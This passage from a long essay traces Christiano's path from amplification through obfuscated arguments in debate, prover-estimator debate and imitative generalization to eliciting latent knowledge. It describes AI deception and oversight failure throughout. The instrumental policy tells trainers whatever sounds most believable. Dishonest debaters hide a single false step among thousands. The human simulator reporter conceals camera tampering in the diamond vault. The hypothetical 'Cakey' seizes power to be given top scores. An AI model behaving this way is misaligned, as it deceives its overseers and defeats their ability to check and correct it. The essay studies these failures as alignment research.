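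Christiano was unsure how widely transfer works, and didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible. He thought transfer was unlikely to work for Alice's thoughts, because the predictor needs a model of her mind but nothing in its training requires it to translate that model into words. Somebody would have to add the machinery for this "last mile" of translation.

His other examples are more ordinary than mind-reading. An account holder can see her bank statement, but she cares about how much money she has. A user can see her screen, but she wants to know whether someone has broken into her computer. In both cases, the visible fact is normally good evidence for the hidden one, but not when someone is manipulating what the person sees.

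A commenter objected that the definition left a gap, because a model might answer the checkable questions correctly and the others falsely without its developers being able to tell. Christiano replied that he counted a fact as accessible only if the transfer gives the correct answer, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made the true weight accessible. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that a correct answer is little use to people who cannot tell that it is correct.

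### The instrumental policy

Developers might hope to train a model to report the information it has learned. Christiano explained why this is difficult by comparing three models, which he called M, M\* and BAD. All three contain the same information about Alice.

| Model | Asked what Alice will say next | Asked whether Alice is happy |
|---|---|---|
| M | Its best prediction | No useful answer |
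| M\* (the honest one) | The same prediction | What its picture of her mind implies |
| BAD (the instrumental policy) | The same prediction | Whatever its trainer will find most believable |

Developers want M\*. They can easily reject M, because it can't produce sensible answers about Alice's feelings. So they might reward a model for answers that are correct where they can check them and consistent and plausible everywhere else. M\* scores well on this test.

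Unfortunately, BAD does too. When asked a question, it instead works out which answer will most please the person training it. That is a question about observable behaviour, so the knowledge in M is enough to answer it. BAD may even be simpler than M\*, because it needs only this substitution, while M\* needs new machinery to turn a representation of Alice's mind into words.

Suppose a trainer asks 1,000 questions and can check the answers to 900. She marks the other 100 answers by how plausible they sound, and for five of those questions the true answer sounds wrong to her. M\* loses five marks and BAD loses none, so training favours BAD. If she never makes such a mistake, the two models get the same score and she has little control over which one training produces.

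BAD scores poorly if the model is too weak to predict its trainer's reactions. But Christiano expected BAD to score at least as well as the honest version by the time a model reached human level. Unlike Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program with its hidden transmitter, BAD only tries to score well on the test.

Christiano listed several possible ways out and trusted none of them on its own:

- Weak models might start out honest, and developers could use each model to check that its slightly stronger successor had not switched to BAD.
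- Developers might learn enough about the inside of a model to tell the two policies apart, even crudely.
- Honesty might take less computation, since BAD seems to have to work out the truth first and then decide what to say.
- Two models that cannot communicate but have to agree on a story might find the truth the easiest one to agree on. He thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work.

A commenter doubted that honesty saves much computation, because an honest model also has to work out what its listener wants to know in order to choose which of many true statements to output, and how precise to make them.

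### Why amplification falls behind

A team of well-behaved assistants could do without inaccessible facts if it did not have to compete with systems that use them. Christiano asked the reader to imagine a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would use up everything it did not measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and it would make no progress in research. He worried that people who rely only on accessible facts would lose to advanced AI in the same way. They might also accept hidden harms in exchange for visible gains, for example by alienating an important ally to improve this quarter's figures, and rivals could trick them into doing so.

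An unaligned AI with an accessible goal can avoid this handicap. Its developers cannot elicit the hidden facts either, but the AI can use everything it knows to pursue its goal without reporting any of it. If it has learned to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes, it may also try to maximise it over the next 50 years. People want one particular thing, to actually be in a good position, and they cannot measure that. Christiano pointed out that the danger requires only that *some* long-term goal be accessible.

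An amplified team adds knowledge by reasoning, but much of what a trained network knows did not come from reasoning. Suppose a network has read ten million maintenance records and can tell from the sound of a pump that it will fail next week. It learned the pattern by trial and error, and the only argument for the pattern may be that it has usually been right. A tree of people reasoning from the physics of pumps may never find it, however large the tree. If the team never finds the pattern, distillation cannot pass it on to the next model.

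When a commenter asked for examples of knowledge that amplification never produces, Christiano began with an operator who asks which action will put her in the best position to flourish over the long term. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether someone is manipulating her. A network's judgment on any of these may be based on internal features that only trial and error has tested.

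Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be "a scalable AI alignment solution on their own". He described the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge as an obstruction in the sense he had used in 2016. Training could now be expected to produce the troubling version of the random rule.

Christiano still called amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, because it deals with other obvious gaps between people and the systems they train, such as speed, size and experience. He also thought it made the remaining difficulty easier to see. But he saw a significant chance that the solution would look totally different and make most of the details of amplification obsolete.

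Christiano did not think MIRI had an answer either. He described its approach to inaccessible knowledge as despair, plus the hope of finding some other way to produce powerful AI. A later reviewer said her attitude was close to MIRI's. She was more pessimistic than Christiano about finding a way to access this knowledge, because she expected any such method to reduce performance or create a new weakness.

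Rohin Shah thought the idea was important but "deceptively hard to reason about". In his Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. That assumes human reasoning keeps working when extended far beyond what anyone can check. If it does, Shah thought AI reasoning probably would too, and the main danger would again be an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal. This weakens the argument where long reasoning can replace experience, but not in the case of the pump, where the knowledge consists of experience.

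### Testing debate on people

The pump example does not rule out using amplification for knowledge that one *can* reach by a long chain of reasoning. Christiano and Barnes had hoped that amplification and debate would capture all of this knowledge, even if the chain was far too long for anyone to read.

Debate is closely related to amplification. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that two models criticise each other's answers instead of delegating every sub-task. They argue only about the part they dispute. In a tree of 1,111 questions, where each splits into ten, a debate therefore covers only four, one on each level. The judge can ignore the rest if she trusts the honest debater to point her to the flaw in the other side's argument.

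*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which people served as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, before judges who knew less physics than they did. Judges hired online were often careless, so the researchers screened them. Judges had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debated problems would be hard for them.

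Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters used ambiguous words and decided what they had meant only after hearing the objection. If a debater were an AI, the researchers could save a copy of it when it made a statement and question the copy later. Because they couldn't copy a person, they brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement and had to explain what it meant.

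Dishonest debaters could also win by being overconfident. Suppose the honest probability of some claim is 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98 times out of 100, and each time he looks slightly more accurate and wins. The researchers therefore stopped counting wins and scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The honest debater then loses 0.098 points on average and the overconfident one loses 0.184, because this score heavily penalizes his rare mistakes.

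These repairs worked well enough that the researchers kept them. But they found no repair for one remaining tactic, which they called the *obfuscated argument*.

### How to hide a flaw

An obfuscated argument splits a false claim into parts so that one part must be false, but nobody can tell which. For example, a dishonest debater might say that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime, and support this with two claims, that it has no factor from 2 to 44 and that it has none from 45 to 89. Together these would prove his case, because any number below 8,100 that is not prime must have a factor from 2 to 89. Here the second claim is false, and anyone with a calculator can find that out.

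Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater can run a standard test that shows the number is not prime, without revealing its factors, so she knows that one of her opponent's two claims is false. To say which, she would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and if she could always tell which claim was false, she could factor the number.

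The method works for any claim. In logic, "B ⇒ S" means "if B, then S", and it is false only when B is true and S is false. Take a false statement S and any unrelated statement B that is 50% likely to be true. Then replace S with two statements:

1. B ⇒ S
2. (B ⇒ S) ⇒ S

If both were true, S would follow, so they make a valid argument for it. Because S is false, exactly one of them is false. It is statement 1 if B is true and statement 2 if B is false. Anyone who doesn't know whether B is true can only give each statement a 50% chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can split both statements again, using new unknowns. After *d* rounds he has 2^*d* statements, only one of which is false.

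| Rounds of splitting | Statements | Chance that ten random checks find the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | certain |
| 5 | 32 | 31% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 100,000 |

An honest opponent of the 1,024-statement argument can't point to the mistake. She can say only that each statement is probably fine but the conclusion is wrong. The judge can't just believe her, because a liar could say the same about a true argument with 1,024 steps. The steps the judge checks will all be correct in the true argument, and almost certainly all be correct in the flawed one.

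Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics problems worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct a misleading argument for every one they had studied, with no obvious way to distinguish it from an honest argument. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had twenty or thirty parts before anyone had finished expanding them. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer, a requirement they called probably unreasonable.

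An expert may well sense that an argument is suspicious. Barnes's example was a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. But that feeling comes from experience, so she cannot break it into steps the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are often right to be 90% confident of an answer even when they could not write out an argument in any reasonable time that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

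The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers studying the problem built the misleading arguments themselves, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested the arguments on other experts. One commenter noticed that in the example of a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater's probabilities were exactly those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. Perhaps a better physicist would have found the mistake. The logical construction doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of physics, though, and it shows that the difficulty can arise in principle.

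### How large a tree anyone can trust

The original case for debate came from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers problems that need a manageable amount of memory but may take astronomically long to solve. Questioning saved copies of the debaters extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to have such debaters, but Christiano and Barnes had hoped that the shortcuts a trained model learns would be enough.

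They now called this hope overly optimistic. With realistic debaters, they wrote, one can essentially trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the problems where someone can write out a full proof of manageable length and a fast checker, possibly using randomness, can verify it. A commenter suggested having each debater write down a complete argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported sentence. Barnes agreed that this would work and was close to how she imagined people using debate in practice, but it only works for arguments short enough to write down.

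A long argument is still safe to trust if its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. Thirty random checks have a 96% chance of finding a flaw if a tenth of the steps must be flawed to overturn the conclusion, but only a 3% chance if a single flawed step out of 1,024 is enough. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust in this way.

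Amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up a question that includes sub-questions the model cannot answer. The person who asked the original question receives a confident conclusion whether or not the model can answer all the sub-questions, and cannot always tell a good breakdown from a bad one without going through all of it.

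The model's own abilities therefore limit how much of the tree of sub-questions people can rely on. If developers can trust only as much of HCH's endless tree as their models could search for mistakes, amplifying beyond that point gives them answers they have no good reason to believe. The limit grows as models improve, and it may still be far beyond what an unaided person could check, but it falls well short of the goal of the 2016 proposal.

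Obfuscated arguments are a precise case of the credit-assignment problem that John Wentworth raised in 2022. They also weaken a possible reply to Yudkowsky's Hessian-free example, which is that a tree of modest thinkers could check an invention it could not have made. Ought's small trial with film reviews had given some support to such checking, but nobody in that trial was trying to hide a single error among a thousand steps.

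Barnes and Christiano distinguished two broad ways of knowing something: reasoning in steps and learning from data. "Inaccessible information" had shown that amplification may miss much of what a model learns from data. They had now found that it may not capture all of a model's reasoning either. They had begun to consider another method, later called imitative generalization, for knowledge that comes from data.

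### Prover-estimator debate

Geoffrey Irving, who had helped invent debate and raised the general worry years before the experiments, kept looking for a solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why having the AI write everything out doesn't avoid the problem. A computation that is short in the AI's own terms can become so long in steps a person can judge that the AI could never produce them all. A debate has to use the short version as a guide to the long one, which is where a dishonest debater can hide a flaw.

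In June 2025, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, splits a claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the false part. The prover then chooses a part and argues that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

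Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 1,000 parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 99.9% probability of being true. To win, the prover has to point to an estimate that is badly wrong. Only the estimate for the false part is, and the prover cannot find that part. Each of the other estimates is off by only a thousandth. If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to at most one in a million. The prover can therefore no longer win by relying on a flaw that neither side can find.

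The main theorem shows that if a claim is false, the estimator can counter the prover without being much more powerful than it. Under the old rules, an honest debater might have had to factor a 617-digit number to win. The theorem also shows that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted if its argument is *stable*, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

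This condition excludes many arguments. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 parts, all of which are true and all of which it needs. The estimator can again give each part a 99.9% probability, and if the errors are independent, the probability that all the parts are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The estimator can then reject the claim, and an honest prover can't point to a bad estimate. If the conclusion needed only any 900 of the parts, the small doubts would not matter. A stable argument therefore looks much like the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano had already considered safe.

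Brown-Cohen and Irving say in their summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since it discourages dishonesty even without stability. That is an improvement, because a system that sometimes fails to establish a truth is better than one that certifies falsehoods. But Christiano wanted aligned AI to be competitive, and an overseer who must reject every correct but fragile argument will fall behind someone who acts on such arguments.

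Barnes praised the mathematics, but in a comment on the summary she wrote that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected its authors to change it. Another commenter thought that people who had worried mainly about lies should change their view, unless the estimator the proof relies on is too hard to obtain in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but not that training will find it.

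The prover can make some arguments stable by supporting each part with several pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide, so that one small doubt no longer changes the result. As with majority votes among copies of a model, this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, by a self-described outsider whose work no specialist had checked, examines that assumption. The 2025 paper acknowledges that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles" (the source of judgments that the debate relies on) and lists this as an open problem.

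Hannah Guan and Charles Hou later described, in *When Debate Fails*, what they call the first complete implementation of the protocol. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on questions about long texts, with answers they could verify. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but report that the incentives still went wrong. One implementation cannot refute a theorem about what ideal players would do, and other training methods may do better. But Guan and Hou report this problem on questions with checkable answers, while amplification and debate were meant for questions whose answers can't be checked.

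## From amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

The new debate rules came too late to affect Christiano's plans. In 2020 he had sketched a method, later known as imitative generalization, for a team of people to use what a network learns from data. By March 2021 he had described a flaw in that method too. The flaw became the main subject of Christiano and colleagues' December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

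### Notes on a million dogs

Barnes explained imitative generalization with photographs of dogs. Suppose people who don't know dog breeds have to name the breed in each photograph of an unlabelled collection. They also have a labelled collection, but it is too large for them to study. Every husky in the labelled collection stands on snow, while some in the unlabelled one stand on grass.

A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn that a white lower half means "husky", a rule that fails when the husky is on grass. Even a person who had never seen a husky would find this rule silly. She would more readily believe that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

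Imitative generalization makes use of her judgment. Developers search for a set of notes, *z*, that would help people label the photographs. The best notes have the highest value of

log P(*z*) + the sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) over all labelled photographs.

P(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes before they see any data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person who trusts the notes would give photograph *x* its correct label *y*. Models learn to predict both judgments, so the search doesn't need a person at every step.

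Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in a million. If both fit the labelled photographs equally well, the wolf rule is favoured 10,000 to 1. Even if the snow rule made the labels 50 times as likely, the wolf rule would still be favoured 200 to 1.

People then use the winning notes to label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to imitate their labeling and labels the rest. People have already decided how a rule learned on snow applies to grass, so that network doesn't have to extrapolate from one to the other.

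### What the notes add to a team

Amplification needs something like these notes because a team that only reasons may miss what a network has learned from data, as in the pump example. A large enough team could go through the training data itself, but as Christiano explained to Filan in December 2021, amplification relies on sub-tasks the model can do, and a model that knows the height of the Eiffel Tower may not know how to look it up.

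Christiano compared the notes to a reference manual. Developers tell people to trust it, measure how well those people then do at a task such as predicting the next word of a web page, and use gradient descent to improve the manual.

The manual also saves work. If the dog collection has ten million photographs and each person can study a thousand a day, a question that depends on the whole collection takes 10,000 person-days. Without the manual, the team must repeat this work for every such question. It could instead leave those questions unanswered and lose to less careful competitors, or accept the model's answers and hope they are true. Barnes therefore did not sharply distinguish making the team more capable from making it safer.

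A person would still need amplification or debate to use the notes, because notes that held everything a large network knows would be far too long for one person. When Filan interviewed Barnes in April 2021, they discussed imitative generalization as an addition to debate. Christiano also thought imitative generalization continued his earlier work and rested on very similar assumptions.

HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is also the upper limit of imitative generalization. It could find the best notes without gradient descent by giving every possible set to a different group of copies, having each group try to label the photographs, and keeping the set that scored best. Notes of only 1,000 bits have about 10^301 possible versions, too many for any real team to test, but HCH has unlimited people. Gradient descent makes the search feasible but can't find anything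 that HCH couldn't. Anyone who shared Yudkowsky's doubts about what a tree of short-lived people can understand would therefore have the same doubts about imitative generalization.

### What if the notes are unreadable?

The notes also have to be in a form that people can use. Christiano told Filan that "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text". For example, a network may have learned that a certain kind of curve in a picture usually belongs to a book. A description of this in words would be much longer than the network's own version, and searching through such descriptions would be much harder than adjusting the network's weights.

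Barnes suggested that the notes could be a neural network with written labels on its parts. If the notes were only text, a blind person trying to name the breeds would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel. If they were a network with parts labelled "floppy ears" or "fluffy coat", she could check which parts respond to a picture and use their labels to work out the breed.

But the labels in the notes may be wrong. Notes that label a snow detector a "husky detector" fit the labelled photographs as well as correct notes would. A person might notice that the "husky detector" ignores ears, tails and fur, and rate the notes as implausible. Barnes left open whether anybody could do this for a large network.

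### A method built on failure stories

In March 2021, Christiano described how he moved from one idea to the next. He proposed a training strategy, then tried to think of a plausible story in which it led to disaster. If he found one, he revised the strategy or looked for another. A story counted if the AI ended up deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction, or if the strategy was too expensive to compete. The story did not have to be likely, because he wanted a strategy that would work whatever neural networks turned out to learn.

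Christiano illustrated the method with his own proposals. Suppose an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the video they like best. The AI may find a plan that hacks the cameras. Christiano next proposed giving people AI assistants, as in amplification. But the AI may have learned its picture of the world through a search too large to divide among assistants, in which case they can't tell what is happening off camera either. He therefore turned to imitative generalization, so that people could use the AI's picture of the world themselves.

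He found a failure story for that too. Suppose the best notes describe the world atom by atom, and people can read the camera's pixels directly from them. Adding notes on which atoms make up a person would not improve the predictions, so the second term in the formula above would stay the same. The first term could only fall, because a longer set of claims is less likely to be true. The search therefore leaves those notes out, and people get perfect predictions of the video without knowing whether anyone in it is alive.

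Christiano noticed that this story was impossible as told, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the AI might still think in terms that were simpler than ours or strange to us, which would raise the same problem.

He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't think of such a story. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. People objected that real networks don't reason as neatly as the ones in his stories. He replied that he had seen no alignment method that works *because* a network is messy, so a method that fails on a tidy network will probably fail on a messy one.

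That is a good reason to take the stories seriously, but it doesn't show how often the failures would happen, so a usable method might fail the same test that amplification failed. Christiano acknowledged this about recursive reward modelling, a method related to amplification in which people use AI help to judge results after the fact. He could describe situations in which it would break down. He thought it quite plausible that they would arise only long after AI had changed the world, but he was not comfortable relying on that in his research.

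### The diamond in the vault

The ELK report turns this method into a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues set the game in a vault that holds a diamond, with an AI controlling the defences. The AI's predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI searches for a sequence after which the diamond still appears safe, and many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow.

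Some of them protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the picture correctly. Its developers want to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

Christiano and colleagues add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal work to answer questions in words. They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure what happened. They worried that this training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

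| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain sight | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the picture and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score. The human simulator is a more precise version of the instrumental policy that Christiano described in 2020. Like that policy, it has an advantage whenever people label a case wrongly.

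### Helping the human to know more

The obvious remedy is to train the reporter on harder cases where somebody knows the truth. The builder starts without AI help. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator uses number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong.

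The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter gets all the training cases right, but it will still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people that physics, using debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues assume these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and that the assistants honestly report what they find. These assumptions set aside Yudkowsky's doubts about whether the assistants would stay aligned. After spending some time on possible obstacles to amplification and debate, Christiano had come to think the most severe ones arose even in this optimistic case.

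The breaker's counterexample is that gradient descent may learn some things with less compute than any process resembling science would need. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more compute to train. If a company can afford to spend only slightly more than its careless rivals, its assistants may never learn everything the predictor has learned. In that case, the human simulator imitates the best-informed human that the budget can produce and still misses some of the tampering.

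The report does not prove that such knowledge exists. It allows that a builder might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent can, but it finds no way to do so.

The builder then tries imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to find the best picture of the world that people could adopt. The breaker replies that the best picture may not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video but could not say whether anyone had stolen anything.

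Christiano and colleagues did not conclude that they were stuck. They imagined aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. Discovering the rules in that code might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years. But if we could watch the simulation produce a video of ourselves, we might recognise within a few years which parts of the code corresponded to tables and people. They wanted an account of how people would recognise the right match for any code they might receive, but they did not have one.

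They also tried to choose between the reporters by their internal workings. One rule was to prefer the simpler reporter, since the translator only has to look up "diamond", while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. Suppose the simulator always takes 100 million numbers to describe. The translator might take one million if the predictor is small, but a billion if it is enormous and uses unfamiliar concepts. The rule would then select the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the enormous one. They found counterexamples to several other such rules, though they thought some could still be part of a solution.

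### Two pictures of the same world

The problem of matching an AI's concepts to ours is called *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things a model of the world is about. Christiano had come to the problem by trying to separate what an AI knows from what it wants. He told Filan about an imaginary AI that derives new facts from old ones, then looks up which action will get its reward button pressed. If people can read the facts, developers can keep the deductions and replace the last step with a better goal.

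If the facts are all about atoms, this no longer works. The AI can easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but it has no entry for whether the people there are happy. It can still predict what they will say on camera, so someone who asks for happy people may get people who only look happy on camera.

Christiano and colleagues did not expect a real AI to think purely in atoms. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a network's thinking match no concept that people have words for. They were also unsure how much of ELK ontology identification covers. Solving it might remove 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%, because networks might also develop goals and ways of learning of their own.

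MIRI had worked on this problem for years. In the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the three researchers called their central difficulty "closely related to ontology identification". In the report, they wrote that MIRI had been interested in ELK long before they were, and that anyone who found it important should give MIRI significant credit for that.

Yudkowsky had already discussed essentially the same failure as the human simulator, under the heading "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". He had focused more on errors in the training data, while Christiano and colleagues worried that training might produce a simulator even with perfect data. In the comments on the announcement, a reader proposed measuring how closely the AI's picture of a situation matches a human's. Christiano replied by asking what would happen if someone connected the camera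 to a box that simulates whatever a human would expect to see. He had first seen this counterexample in a MIRI paper by Jessica Taylor and colleagues.

But he had reached the problem from the opposite direction to MIRI, which had started with the concepts. He told Filan that he preferred to work on a particular algorithm until it needed a better theory of, say, optimization, because by then he would know what the theory had to do. The ELK report also sets a less demanding goal than MIRI did. It covers only plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leaves out borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond atom by atom over many years.

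One commenter doubted that plain questions could avoid the harder ones. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how humans happen to see the world, and that a powerful search may find the cases where our concepts break down. Another commenter did not see how it could be clear whether the diamond was there if no observations would tell a person. Christiano replied to the second commenter that one can describe simple worlds in which the diamond has clearly stayed or gone, even though no person there could find out which. All the known strategies failed in such clear cases, so he saw no need to settle the unclear ones first.

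### What was left of amplification

The ELK report kept much of the older programme. Like the explainer in Christiano's work on informed oversight, its reporter shares a model's weights and tells the overseer what the model knows. The report also kept the demand for competitiveness, and its counterexample about science depends mainly on that demand.

Amplification kept a supporting role. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI called Cakey that learns to bake by getting marks out of ten, and eventually seizes power to force everyone to give it tens. To get the same baking skill without the seizure of power, they would use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that let a person and her AI assistants bake as well as Cakey. A solution to ELK would tell her what the instructions mean for things she cares about, such as whether people stay alive. She would then score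 possible futures, and a new model would learn from her scores, which is a form of distillation. They expected ELK to contain much of the difficulty of the whole plan.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also recommended amplification for immediate use. For someone handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, it proposed pushing debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible, training many different reporters, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

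Christiano and colleagues gave up the idea that a strong enough overseer solves the problem. In 2018, Christiano had expected the amplified team to understand whatever a new model was doing because the team was smarter than the model. In the ELK report, even the smartest team available may not know what the model knows, so the training itself has to favour an honest reporter. Corrigibility was also no longer central. Christiano and colleagues listed clarifying it among the problems they were not working on, although they thought some of these problems might come up again during their work.

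Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A later reviewer of the announcement said ELK was still an open problem, and Chen and colleagues left ELK out of their 2026 experiment with automated researchers.

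## What drove the move: MIRI's critiques, internal difficulties or circumstances

By the end of 2021, Christiano had stopped treating amplification as his main line of research, and he and his colleagues were working on ELK instead. He never renounced amplification, and other people kept developing closely related methods, which he continued to recommend, so "decline" is a strong word for the change. He may have changed direction because of MIRI's arguments, flaws he found in the proposal himself, or changes in his job and way of working.

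### What he stopped doing, and what continued

In 2021, a reader noticed that many of the articles on amplification dated from 2018 and asked whether anyone was still pursuing it. Christiano answered that he still considered it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but admitted that it was "still not really fleshed out" and that various versions of it were unsatisfactory. He saw it as one training strategy among several, not a paradigm as the reader had called it, and said that if he had a paradigm, it was his method of failure stories.

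That year he also told Filan about research by other people that he found exciting, including work on a gradual process in which a model helps people answer harder questions as it improves, and their answers become training data for a better model. This is essentially the amplification loop. He suggested practising on tasks where the trainers lack an ability that others have. For example, blind people could train a model to describe scenes to them, and sighted people could then check its descriptions.

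In December 2022, a year after the ELK report, Christiano included iterated amplification in a list of concrete safety measures that he offered to discuss with a more pessimistic researcher. He sketched a setup in which one network has two outputs. A planner proposes actions, and a supervisor answers people's questions about the proposals to help them score each one. Both learn from the same data. Christiano said his own work concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. By then he was treating ELK as a repair to AI-assisted oversight, which he still wanted.

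Research on debate has also continued. Irving and his co-authors published new rules for it in June 2025, and Guan and Hou later trained language models under those rules. Recursive reward modelling came from a DeepMind paper by Jan Leike, who Christiano told Filan had taken over from him at OpenAI. In 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* still listed better oversight among the leading candidates for tasks that are hard to supervise, and Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 came close to one step of Christiano's induction.

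None of this work shows that the full loop would succeed. But nobody has run it at a scale where it could fail in the way Yudkowsky feared, so it would be wrong to say that the field tried amplification, found that it failed and dropped it.

### The order of events

In *Inaccessible Information* (3 June 2020), Christiano set out the limit that he later named as a reason for moving on. In *Announcing the alignment research center* (27 April 2021), he said that he was now working full-time at the new non-profit. These dates help to separate the possible causes.

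| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Christiano proposes capability amplification and describes several possible obstructions |
| 2017 | He joins OpenAI |
| March to July 2018 | Yudkowsky writes his memo, MIRI publishes it with Christiano's replies, and the two argue again about the FAQ |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues publish the puzzle experiments |
| August 2019 | He tells AI Impacts that he is still fairly optimistic about amplification |
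| June 2020 | He describes inaccessible information |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments |
| March 2021 | He explains his method of failure stories and a flaw in imitative generalization |
| April 2021 | He announces the Alignment Research Center |
| December 2021 | He, Cotra and Xu publish the ELK report |

Christiano kept working on amplification for the more than two years between Yudkowsky's memo and *Inaccessible Information*. The memo could have influenced him slowly, but he didn't give up on amplification as soon as Yudkowsky published it.

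Christiano's change of job also can't explain how he found the two limits, because he had described both and sketched imitative generalization by the end of 2020, while he was still at OpenAI. Leaving may have given him more time to work on these problems.

### Christiano's own explanation

The best evidence about Christiano's reasons is his 2021 answer to the reader who asked whether amplification was still alive. He named two limits, the first of which was inaccessible information. The second was how large a tree of sub-questions anyone can usefully rely on, which he compared to the problem of obfuscated arguments. He then wrote that "these issues motivated Imitative Generalization".

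This is his own account, and people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, but he gave it in the year of the move, in reply to a direct question, and pointed to particular work. He also had no obvious motive to hide MIRI's influence, since he had repeatedly conceded points to Yudkowsky in public in 2018.

The answer covers only the step from amplification to imitative generalization. About the next step, Christiano said that imitative generalization clearly didn't handle every possible case, and that he and his colleagues were now trying to focus on the hardest ones and would write about this soon. The ELK report fits that description well, so the same search for hard cases probably led him to ELK.

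He added that he had discussed some of these issues before 2018, but that it had not been clear how much they would require fundamental changes to the algorithm rather than small adjustments. So he knew about some of the limits while he was still enthusiastic, and later came to see them as more serious.

He didn't say what changed his estimate. For obfuscated arguments, the most likely cause is the experiments with Barnes, because the experimenters had fixed several other ways of cheating in a debate but couldn't fix this one. There was no comparable experiment for inaccessible information. In 2020 he described that work as part of a long process of zooming in on an obstruction, which suggests that his own thinking was the main cause.

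### Had he become more pessimistic?

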